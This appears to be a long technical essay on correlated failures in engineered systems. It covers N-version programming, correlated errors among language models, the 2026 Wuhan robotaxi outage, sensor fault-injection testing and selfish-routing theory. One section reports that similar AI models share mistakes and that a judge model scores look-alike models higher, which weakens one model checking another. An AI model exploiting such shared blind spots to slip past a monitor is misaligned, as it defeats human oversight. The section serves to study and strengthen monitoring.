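Duplicating a program gives no protection against its bugs, because both copies contain them. One proposed remedy, N-version programming, has separate teams write the program from the same specification and takes the majority output. It works as well as simple probability suggests only if the teams' mistakes are independent.

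Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without working together. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

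Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed.

Their counts also show how much a majority vote would have helped. A program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs per million. In a group of three picked at random, two or more failed on about 37 inputs per million, 19 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1 per million. When one program failed, another picked at random failed with it about 2% of the time. In the beta-factor model this is a β of about 0.02, which was enough to remove most of the benefit expected from voting.

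Capable programmers working alone made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. Some, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers.

Advocates of N-version programming objected that student work did not represent a controlled industrial project. The experiment also covered a single small problem with random inputs, so its factor of ten does not carry over to other software. The results are still strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently just because their teams never spoke.

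### AI models that make the same mistakes

Learned models have more in common than those students did, because developers train many of them on overlapping data, with similar methods, and sometimes on each other's output.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applications. In one public set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

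*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on about 81% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement beyond chance is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model used as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

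These results matter whenever one model checks another. For example, one model might make an error in 5% of its decisions, and a second model that has to approve each decision might also be wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the checker approves a wrong decision in 0.25% of cases. If the checker is wrong on 40% of the cases where the first model is wrong, that rate is 2%, eight times as high, even though the checker's held-out accuracy is 95% in both scenarios.

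When one model checks another's decisions, testers should count how many errors it catches among decisions the first model got wrong. Comparing several models' answers exposes errors when the models give different wrong answers, but when they give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation.

More accurate models can still be the better choice even when their errors are more correlated, because safety depends on how often both models are wrong at once. If two models each err in 10% of cases and share 30% of those errors, both are wrong in 3% of cases. If better models err in 4% and share half of those errors, both are wrong in 2%. A check of another kind, such as a distance sensor, a fixed rule or a calculation, may add more protection than a second language model because its errors have different sources.

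Both studies used models available before mid-2025, and neither tested robotaxis or drones. Their percentages do not transfer to driving models, but they are a good reason to measure joint errors in those models too.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, and traffic police began receiving reports at about 8:57 PM. Early the next day, police said the preliminary finding was a system failure. They said everyone had left the vehicles safely and reported no injuries, but they were still investigating the exact cause (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

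The widely repeated figure of at least 100 stopped vehicles came from a traffic police officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, not from that statement, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other counts range from about 80 to 200. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the city's Apollo Go fleet at more than 1,000, so most of the fleet apparently did not stop in traffic. Nobody has publicly explained how the stopped vehicles differed from the rest. They may have shared a network or a software version, or the others may have been parked.

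A stop that would be a minor problem for one vehicle was dangerous at this scale. Some cars stopped on elevated ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, and videos showed that other vehicles had hit a few of them. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, said driverless technology may be safer than human drivers on average but "still go wrong in completely new ways".

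#### The competing explanations

Most explanations involve the connection between the cars and Baidu's computers. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in Lu's car said the cause was a "network issue". FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a customer service agent told another passenger the same. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a cloud communication fault or a weakness in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop".

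By July, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented a lost cloud connection as the established cause, but named no source. Carscoops (2026) instead cites an unnamed person who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the vehicles to stop and collect data on the spot.

Neither version has official confirmation. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause as of late July. FintecDaily wrote on 5 September that Baidu still had not done so.

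The network explanation has more support, but much of it traces back to customer service messages, which may have described only a symptom, since a car that cannot reach its server has a network issue whatever the cause. Lu's car eventually pulled off the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded. This suggests that at least one car could still drive and was waiting for an instruction, which fits either a lost connection or a mistaken order to stop.

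The failure that evening also affected vehicles that had worked normally. Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan until August, when residents could order its cars again, but only in some outlying districts. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences to any company, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze lasted until an industry-wide review ended in late June.

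### Tests that remove a shared dependency

The two explanations for Wuhan call for different tests. If the cars lost their connection, cutting the connection in a test could have revealed the problem. If engineers sent a harmful order, the connection was working, and testers would have needed to send a bad order to a simulated fleet. A test programme has to cover both cases, because a shared service can stop sending messages or send wrong ones.

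#### Mapping what vehicles share

Testers first list everything a vehicle needs from outside itself and everything inside it that is identical in other vehicles. For each item, they record how many vehicles rely on it, how long a vehicle can manage without it and what the item itself depends on. Recording these dependencies often reveals that a backup can fail for the same reason as the system it is meant to replace. For example, a car connected to two mobile networks has little protection if both operators use the same mast or electricity supply.

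Design documents will miss some dependencies, so testers should also block a parked vehicle's outside connections one at a time and note what stops working. Losing a login service or letting a security certificate expire may matter as much as losing the map.

| Shared dependency | Remove it | Make it wrong | A hidden link to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Cut every connection at once | Delay messages or drop half of them | Two operators with the same masts |
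| Cloud service | Block all of its servers | Send a mistaken stop order to every vehicle | Login and map services in one data centre |
| Software version | Crash one module in every vehicle that runs it | Release an update with a planted fault | Different versions that use the same library |
| Electricity | Switch off depots and chargers | Report chargers as working when they are not | Backup batteries of the same age and type |

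#### Removing one item for the whole fleet

Next, testers remove each item for all the vehicles that share it, much as electricity planners simulate the loss of one part of a grid. Trying this first on a public road would recreate the outage. A safer sequence is one parked car, then a small group on a closed track, then hundreds of simulated vehicles connected to a copy of the company's servers.

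The final stage can expose problems that testing a single car cannot. Suppose a car without a connection stops in its lane and a crew needs 20 minutes to reach and move it. If 100 cars stop at once and the company has 10 crews, the last cars block their lanes for 200 minutes, even if the resulting jams do not slow the crews down.

Testers should also vary the length of the interruption. A car may tolerate a gap of 10 seconds but stop after 30. If every car uses the same limit, lengthening a harmless gap of 29 seconds to 31 can stop the whole fleet almost at once. When the connection returns, all the cars may try to log in and request assistance together, so the test has to cover the recovery, as a load test does.

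#### Reaching a safe place without help

A vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as being parked out of traffic. Zhu argued that the Wuhan vehicles should have been able to pull over to the roadside. According to ifeng, a final draft of a Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require an automated driving system to handle unstable communications or a loss of remote assistance by itself.

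The test should confirm that the manoeuvre does not depend on whatever testers have removed. A car that needs the cloud to choose a parking place can't park when the cloud is down, and the passenger's emergency button won't work if it uses the failed network. The result also depends on where the car starts. A car on a quiet street may reach the kerb easily, while one on an elevated road has nowhere to pull over. Driving slowly to the next exit may then be safer than stopping, if the car's sensors and steering still work.

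A useful measure is the share of vehicles that leave live traffic lanes within a set time, along with the total minutes the rest spend blocking a lane. If every controlled stop counted as a success, a fleet that halted in the middle of a ring road would pass.

#### Limiting mistaken orders and updates

Testers check whether the company's controls limit the number of vehicles affected by a harmful order or faulty update. A server could require a second person's approval before stopping more than a small share of the fleet. New software could go to 30 of 3,000 vehicles first and to the rest after several days without trouble. Testers could plant a fault in a simulated release to see whether staff notice it and halt the release in time.

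These limits can delay necessary safety measures. When an update repairs a dangerous defect, as Waymo's freeway update was meant to do, a gradual release leaves most cars with the defect for longer. The company can reduce that risk by keeping cars with the old software away from the conditions in which the defect matters. A cap on stop orders can delay a justified emergency stop, so the drill should include one emergency in which the whole fleet has to stop, and measure how long the approval takes.

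## Degraded and missing sensor data

A car can usually detect a lost connection within seconds, because messages stop arriving. Problems with its own sensors are often harder to detect. A camera behind a dirty windscreen keeps sending images at the normal rate, so the software has to detect the problem from the images themselves.

### How each sensor degrades

Most autonomous vehicles combine several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a cloud of 3D points, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Satellite positioning works out a location from the arrival times of signals. Any of these sensors can lose data or produce wrong data that looks normal.

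| Sensor | How data go missing | How data become wrong but look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud covers the lens, or glare washes out part of the image | A colour shift makes a green light look red |
| Lidar | Fog absorbs pulses, so distant objects vanish | A bump turns the sensor on its mount, or raindrops create false points |
| Radar | Wet snow blocks the cover | An echo off a crash barrier looks like another vehicle |
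| Satellite positioning | A jammer drowns out the signals | Reflections from buildings, or counterfeit signals, shift the position |

Delay can affect all four. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in 200 milliseconds, so an image that arrives 200 milliseconds late shows the view from 4 metres back, even if it is sharp.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. It separates damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens, from interference by the surroundings, such as snow or another car's lidar. Interference can cause correlated failures across a fleet, because a snowstorm can degrade the cameras and lidar of every car in the city at once, whereas a cracked lens affects only one car.

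### Why a plausible error is worse than silence

Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away. The camera software estimates the distance correctly, with a typical error of 3 metres. A faulty lidar gives 40 metres, and the system still uses the lidar's usual error of 0.1 metres. A standard way to combine the two is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the camera a weight of 0.11 and the lidar a weight of 100. The combined estimate is 39.99 metres, almost the same as the faulty lidar reading. If the lidar had sent nothing, the system would have used the camera's estimate of 30 metres.

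A consistency check can catch some of these errors. The two sensors normally disagree by about 3 metres, so a rule that rejects differences of more than three times that, or about 9 metres, would catch the 10-metre error but miss an 8-metre one.

Missing sensor data is safer than incorrect data only if the system detects that it is missing. A timeout occurs when a lidar stops sending scans, but the system may mistake missing points within a scan for an empty road.

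Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed minutes apart in light rain in December 2024, at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Records of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, link both crashes to faulty lidar readings. Because of these readings, the software registered a landing and cut power to the propellers while the drones were more than 50 metres above the ground. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain. The MK30 also lacked the contact switches that confirmed touchdown on an earlier model, although Amazon disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

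A missing altitude reading would not have looked like a landing. The update also made earlier flights in rain poor evidence about the new software, so testers need to repeat sensor tests whenever the code that interprets a sensor changes.

### Injecting a fault

Fault injection means adding a fault to a working system on purpose. The tester decides what the fault does to the data, where to add it, how strong it is and how long it lasts, and then lets the system drive.

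#### Choosing a fault model

A fault model is a rule for turning good data into bad data. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate the effect of fog, rain and snow on lidar by deleting points at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

e^(−αd),

where α sets the severity. At α = 0.02 per metre, about 82% of the points from an object 10 metres away survive, but only 14% of those from an object 100 metres away. The model also adds false points close to the car, to imitate reflections from droplets.

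Different models of the same weather can affect a detector by very different amounts. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three fog models to one lidar recording. On average, the detector still found 95% of the objects it had found without fog under the first model, 88% under the second and 77% under the third. A claim that a car "passed the fog test" therefore means little unless it specifies the fog model and its settings.

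#### Choosing where to add it

Testers can alter the raw sensor data or the messages that one software module sends to another. Altering raw images tests the whole chain, including the perception software that finds objects. If the car is moving, the data must be altered quickly. One snow model took about 36 seconds per lidar scan, so Lambertenghi and colleagues could not use it on a car whose lidar produces a scan every 200 milliseconds.

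Altering messages takes fewer resources and is more precise. A tester can delete one pedestrian from the list of detected objects for exactly half a second and see how the planner responds. But the perception software might never make that mistake, or might make several others with it.

NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* describes an early tool of this kind, ASTAA, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It sends abnormal inputs to a program until the program behaves unsafely, then lists the problems it found. The inputs include sensor values outside the possible range and values that cause a division by zero. For example, a program that calculates the time to a collision by dividing distance by closing speed might fail when the closing speed is zero.

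ASTAA works through a program's external interfaces, so testers do not need the source code and can test a single module long before the vehicle is finished. They can also repeat the same inputs on each new version, which Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* calls virtually impossible with traditional methods. Testers can usefully start with invalid values because a program should always reject them. But a program that rejects a speed of −500 may still accept a speed that is wrong by 20%, so tests like ASTAA's do not replace tests with plausible errors.

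#### Setting severity and duration

Two sensor faults can have the same severity score but differ in important ways. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives every pixel a damage value from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed) and uses the average as the severity of the fault. Mud that destroys a tenth of the image and haze that damages every pixel by a tenth both have a severity of 10%, but only the mud can hide a pedestrian completely.

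The duration of a dropout needs the same care, because driving software often contains time limits. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the tracking module treats an obstacle as gone after more than a second without a detection, so a 0.9-second dropout may do little harm while a 1.1-second one erases the obstacle's history. Testers should include some dropouts shorter and some longer than each time limit they know about.

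#### Running the test and recording the outcome

The test has to run in a closed loop, and it needs a matching run without the fault. If the car collides in both runs, the sensor fault did not cause the collision.

Testers should record blocked traffic and unfinished trips as well as collisions, because a car that stops for no reason and stays stopped has failed even if it hits nothing. They should also record how long the system took to notice the fault and whether it reached a safe state.

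### FADE and Baidu Apollo

Tian and colleagues built these steps into a tool called FADE and used it to test Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines camera and lidar data. FADE is a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs to find ones that cause failures. For each fault, it creates 100 traffic scenarios and discards any in which the car breaks a rule even without the fault. It then adjusts the fault's settings, such as the angle of a tilted lidar, and keeps the settings that bring the car closer to a collision or push it further from its normal path.

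FADE counts four kinds of violation: hitting something, obstructing another road user, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach the destination. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Fault | Violations in a run of 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lidar turned on its mount | 95 |
| Lidar shifted on its mount | 90.6 |
| Rain, snow or dirt on the lidar | 85.8 |
| Some lidar beams lost | 60.8 |
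| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Overexposed camera | 28.1 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Camera turned on its mount | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |

A misaligned lidar is an example of a plausible error. If the sensor turns by 2 degrees, a car 50 metres ahead appears about 1.75 metres to one side, roughly half a lane. Every object still looks sharp and solid but appears in the wrong place. Losing beams made the data visibly worse but caused fewer violations than misalignment did. Misaligning a camera by the same amount did almost no harm, because Apollo relies on lidar for distances. A system with a different design could be more sensitive to camera misalignment.

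Some faults mattered only in particular situations. A colour shift towards red made Apollo read green lights as red and stop at junctions, while a shift towards yellow made it read yellow lights as green and drive through.

FADE searches for the most harmful settings within a range that Tian and colleagues chose, so the figure of 95 does not mean that a misaligned lidar causes problems 95% of the time. A smaller range might give fewer violations. The comparison between faults also depends on the chosen ranges, and nobody can say that the range for a tilted lidar is as severe as the range for a dirty camera.

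#### Tests on a physical vehicle

Tian and colleagues then recreated some of the simulated failures with a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted and moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of cars and pedestrians.

On average, 60% of the selected failures recurred in physical tests with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with a tilted lidar, 80% with a displaced lidar and 92% with strong light. This is good evidence that most of these failures were not artifacts of the simulator. However, the physical tests used only cases that had already failed in simulation, so they could not show how many real failures the simulator misses. Repeating some cases that the simulated car had passed would have shown this.

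### Inputs that slow detection

A car with working sensors can still have outdated information if its software processes their data too slowly. *ADPerf*, by Pham, Costa and colleagues, measured this delay in Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's lidar detector took 116 milliseconds per scan on average, or about 8.6 scans a second. The test recording supplied 20 scans a second, and Apollo dropped more than half of them. The detector could not keep up even at Apollo's default rate of 10 scans a second.

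Processing time also rose with the number of objects. A straight line fitted to Apollo's results gives about 101 milliseconds plus 0.8 milliseconds per detection, so a street with 50 detected objects would take about 40 milliseconds longer to process than an empty one. Fewer than 0.3% of the frames in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, led to more than 50 detections. A held-out test on nuScenes is therefore very weak evidence of how a system handles crowded scenes, and accuracy scores don't measure processing time.

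The ADPerf tool creates harder scans by adding noise beside existing objects, adding new objects or moving objects closer together. Adding objects slowed the detector used in Autoware by 11.5 milliseconds on average. Extra objects hardly affected the detector used in Apollo, but noise slowed it by up to 6.2 milliseconds. These delays are small, and when Pham and colleagues fed the resulting gaps to a separate program that predicts how other road users will move, its forecasts changed by a fraction of a metre.

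The effect was much larger in a closed loop. In a simulation, Autoware had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which it normally did in 30 seconds. With four more vehicles in the next lane, the share of scans that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped indefinitely. Pham and colleagues traced the failure to dropped scans, which made the tracker lose some vehicles and then treat them as new arrivals. Without a history for these vehicles, Autoware predicted their paths poorly, so the planner kept replanning, which used even more computing time.

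This is a single demonstration, though they report similar outcomes in other scenarios. As with the overloaded support desk in San Francisco, the problem was a queue, but this one was inside a single car. The detector's accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the cause.

### Benchmarks with corrupted data

Researchers have tested perception software on damaged data for years, mostly without a car. The best-known early benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and snow, to a standard set of photographs at five severities. For each corruption c, the score divides the tested model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older model:

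CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

E is the tested model's error rate at each severity, and A is AlexNet's. If the tested model's error rate under fog averages 50% and AlexNet's averages 80%, the score for fog is 62.5%. The overall score is the mean over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the mean.

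In 2023, Dong and colleagues applied the idea to the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, with 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data. They measured the relative loss

(AP on clean data − AP on corrupted data) / AP on clean data,

where AP, average precision, is a standard score for detecting objects. A detector that falls from 60 to 45 loses 25%, while one that falls from 40 to 36 loses only 10%. The second looks more robust, but it is worse in both conditions, so the relative loss should always appear beside the scores themselves.

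Newer planners produce a path instead of a list of objects, and researchers often judge them on recorded drives. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports collision rates on nuScenes for one such planner, BridgeAD. Its planned paths led to a collision in 0.09% of cases with all its cameras, 0.22% with only the front camera, and 1.83% with blank images.

The collision rate rises twentyfold, but because this is a replay test, a planner with no view of the road still appears to avoid a collision more than 98% of the time.

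Closeness to the human driver's path can also be a misleading measure of safety when sensor data is degraded. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that UniAD and another learned planner, VAD, stayed fairly close to that path under sensor corruption but did poorly on collision measures.

### Does lost accuracy predict crashes?

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested 41 camera faults and 31 lidar faults with a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They first measured each fault's effect on recorded data, then injected it into the live sensor stream while the car drove at 20 km/h. One driving system steered from camera images alone, and the other used lidar to find obstacles and plan around them.

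They conclude that offline results only weakly predict failures on the road, but their detailed results seem more mixed. The following table splits the faults they could test on the road into two halves, by how much each fault changed the system's output on recorded data.

| System | Faults with the larger offline effect | Faults with the smaller offline effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13 of 18 caused a failed run | 2 of 18 caused a failed run |
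| Lidar | 9 of 10 caused a failed run | 7 of 10 caused a failed run |

For the camera system, the offline error was quite useful for choosing which faults to try first, but some harmful faults had a small offline error. A filter that keeps only fine detail changed the steering very little on recorded images, yet with the filter at full strength the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops changed the steering on recorded images eight times as much, but the car completed the route.

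Part of the reason is that averaging the errors discards their order. Steering errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, while a constant error of the same size carries the car out of its lane.

For the lidar system, the offline result barely helped distinguish harmful faults from harmless ones. One method of thinning the points made the detector lose about a quarter of its objects, yet the car completed every run. With random false points, the detector lost less than 4%, but the car failed at all three severities. The detector found parked cars in most frames but kept losing and regaining them, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

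The lidar runs also fit the idea that false data are worse than missing data. All nine faults that added noise or false points caused at least one failure, compared with three of the six that only removed points. This is only modest support, because the groups are small and the number of removed points varied.

The experiment covered one street, one speed and two fairly simple driving systems, with few repeats. It left out camera fog and rain because those effects took too long to compute on the moving car. The testers began at the highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure, which saves road time but is sound only if more severe faults are always worse. Some were not; the camera model's steering errors under simulated smoke, for example, peaked at the fourth of five levels.

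Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera model with corrupted copies of its training images. The retrained model performed better with real mud, raindrops and glare, and drove as well as before in good conditions. Simulated faults can therefore help improve a system as well as test it, provided the testers leave some kinds of fault out of the training data and save them for the final test.

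### Recognising bad input

A car that can detect when its camera is unreliable can slow down, rely on other sensors or stop. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do this by measuring how far an input lies from the model's training data. A detector might compare the input with stored examples or check how uncertain the model is about its answer. Hodge and colleagues also include detecting unsafe outputs, such as a dangerous plan, because a model can be wrong about inputs that resemble its training data, and checking the input alone will not catch those errors.

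#### Misses and false alarms

Most detectors produce a number, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A low threshold misses few bad inputs but raises many false alarms. Because bad inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector seems accurate.

Suppose the camera data are bad in 1 minute out of every 1,000. Over 100,000 minutes, that makes 100 bad minutes.

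| Threshold | Alarms in bad minutes | Alarms in good minutes | Bad minutes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | about 100 | 41% |

The right alarm threshold depends on the response. Slowing down slightly does little harm, so a weak alarm can trigger it. Stopping in a traffic lane should require stronger evidence because it can cause an accident.

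False alarms also add up across a fleet. If 800 cars each raise a false alarm in 5% of minutes and request remote assistance each time, they send an average of 40 requests a minute. That would take up the entire capacity of the 20-person support desk described earlier, leaving none for when fog arrives and many cars raise genuine alarms at once.

Tao and colleagues' driving model estimates how reliable each part of the camera image and lidar scan is and gives damaged areas less weight, so it can discount a muddy patch without ignoring the rest of the image. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, they report that it drove better than comparable models when the camera, the lidar or both were faulty. They kept the test routes and fault severities out of training, but the model learned from simulated faults of the same general kinds, which makes this an easier test than faults nobody thought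 to simulate.

#### Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

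NHTSA asked whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system had failed to detect the poor visibility or had warned the driver only just before impact. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

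In a supervised system, the timing of a warning matters as much as the warning itself, because a driver who has been watching passively needs time to understand the situation and take over. A monitor that detects every case of glare, but only half a second before impact, has a perfect detection rate and still gives the driver too little time to react. Testers should therefore measure the time from the start of the glare to the alarm, and from the alarm to the last moment at which braking would still work.

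### The "Dual Stress" experiment

The experiment in *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that last useful moment. It tests whether a monitor's collision warnings still work when the sensor data are bad. The monitor does not try to recognise bad data.

The monitor uses numbers that the car's controller already computes. Many times a second, the controller searches for the best short-term plan that keeps a safe distance from every obstacle. The same calculation gives each obstacle a multiplier, which measures how much the plan would improve if the safety rule were slightly looser. A high multiplier means the car has difficulty avoiding that obstacle. The monitor adds up the multipliers over the planned steps, giving later steps less weight, and raises an alarm if the sum rises too far above its starting level.

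A car can be close to an obstacle without this difficulty. In six pairs of simulated tests, another car cut in along exactly the same path. The alarm stayed silent when the next lane was free and sounded when another car blocked it.

#### Results with good data

Chahine and colleagues compared this alarm with 15 conventional ones based on distance, speed and time to collision. They fixed their hypothesis and pass mark in advance. They set every threshold on 500 simulated scenarios and froze them all before opening the 2,000 test scenarios. Each threshold allowed false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenarios.

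The car collided in 316 test scenarios. In 309 of them, braking after the scenario began could have prevented the collision. The stress alarm gave a timely warning in 213 of these 309 scenarios (69%), and at least one of the 15 conventional alarms did in 146 (47%). Only the stress alarm was in time in 85 scenarios, only conventional alarms were in 18, and no alarm was in 78.

When Chahine and colleagues reran the 85 cases with full braking from the moment of the stress alarm, the car avoided 82 of the collisions. They have not yet tried braking at other times for comparison, so some of those collisions might have been just as easy to avoid without the alarm.

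#### Results with corrupted data

They then repeated the test with the same thresholds under eleven conditions, also specified in advance. Six changed the vehicle, for example its mass or the grip of its tyres. Under these six, the stress alarm's share of collisions that no other alarm caught in time barely changed, staying between 23.4% and 27.5%. The other five conditions corrupted the measurements.

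| Measurements | Collisions that braking could have prevented | Caught in time only by the stress alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 309 | 85 (27.5%) |
| Random noise | 289 | 74 (25.6%) |
| 5% of measurements lost | 334 | 88 (26.3%) |
| 50 ms delay | 578 | 147 (25.4%) |
| 100 ms delay | 969 | 192 (19.8%) |
| 100 ms delay, noise and losses together | 1,066 | 181 (17.0%) |

Delay did far more harm than noise or lost measurements, at least at the levels tested. A delayed measurement is clean and believable but out of date. At its normal speed of 3 metres per second, the car travels 30 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, half the distance it is supposed to keep from an obstacle.

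The preregistered pass mark overstates how well the stress alarm copes with degraded data. It required the alarm to be the only timely warning in more than 0.5% of all scenarios. That figure rose from 4.25% with normal data to 9.05% in the worst condition, but only because there were many more collisions to warn about. As a share of collisions, it fell from 27.5% to 17.0%. Chahine and colleagues point this out and call corrupted sensing the main weakness of their signal.

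The conventional alarms became more valuable as the data got worse. With normal data, they were the only timely warning in 18 cases. That number rose to 169 with a 100-millisecond delay and to 308 in the combined condition, well above the stress alarm's 181. A designer who looked only at the normal results might have removed the conventional alarms as nearly redundant.

The experiment gives no false-alarm rates for the corrupted conditions. The thresholds were fixed at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less with good data, but corrupted data could have raised that rate, which would make some of the additional warnings less impressive. The experiment also simulated a one-tenth-scale car among vehicles moving at constant speed, so the percentages do not apply to real roads.

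Both kinds of alarm used the same corrupted measurements as the controller. If a sensor places an obstacle a metre to the left, the controller plans around the wrong position and the monitor detects no problem with the plan. To find errors that both miss, testers have to inject the fault before the data reach the controller or the monitor, and judge the result by the vehicle's true position, which neither receives.

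## Congestion created by the systems' own choices

A fleet with working sensors, no faults and ordinary demand can still overload a road if too many of its vehicles choose it. The crowded side street described earlier is a small example. Economists and transport researchers have studied such choices for a century, and testers can use their theory to decide what to measure.

### When nobody gains by switching

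Suppose many drivers make the same trip every day, and each changes route after finding a quicker one. If the traffic settles, every route in use takes the same time and no unused route is quicker. This is the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching alone. It can differ from the system optimum, the split of traffic that minimizes total travel time.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it is at most 4/3 if the delay on every road is a linear function of its traffic, so selfish choices add at most a third to the optimal total.

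Fleet operators cannot rely on that third as a general limit, because Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to that under the best plan has no upper bound when delays can rise more steeply, as waiting times do in a queue close to capacity. They found a weaker guarantee, that the equilibrium total never exceeds what the best plan would need for twice as much traffic. Their main results also assume that each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic, which fits commuters better than a company that runs a third of a city's cars.

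#### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, illustrates this with an example of 4,000 drivers.

Each driver can go from start to finish through town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from A to the finish is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

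The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to travel. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so it is always faster than a wide one. Every driver now takes the narrow road to A, the free link to B and the second narrow road, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Returning to an old route would take a driver 85 minutes, so no driver switches back.

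The link could have shortened the average trip slightly. If only 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average would be about 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would need 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so more drivers would move to the link until the advantage was gone.

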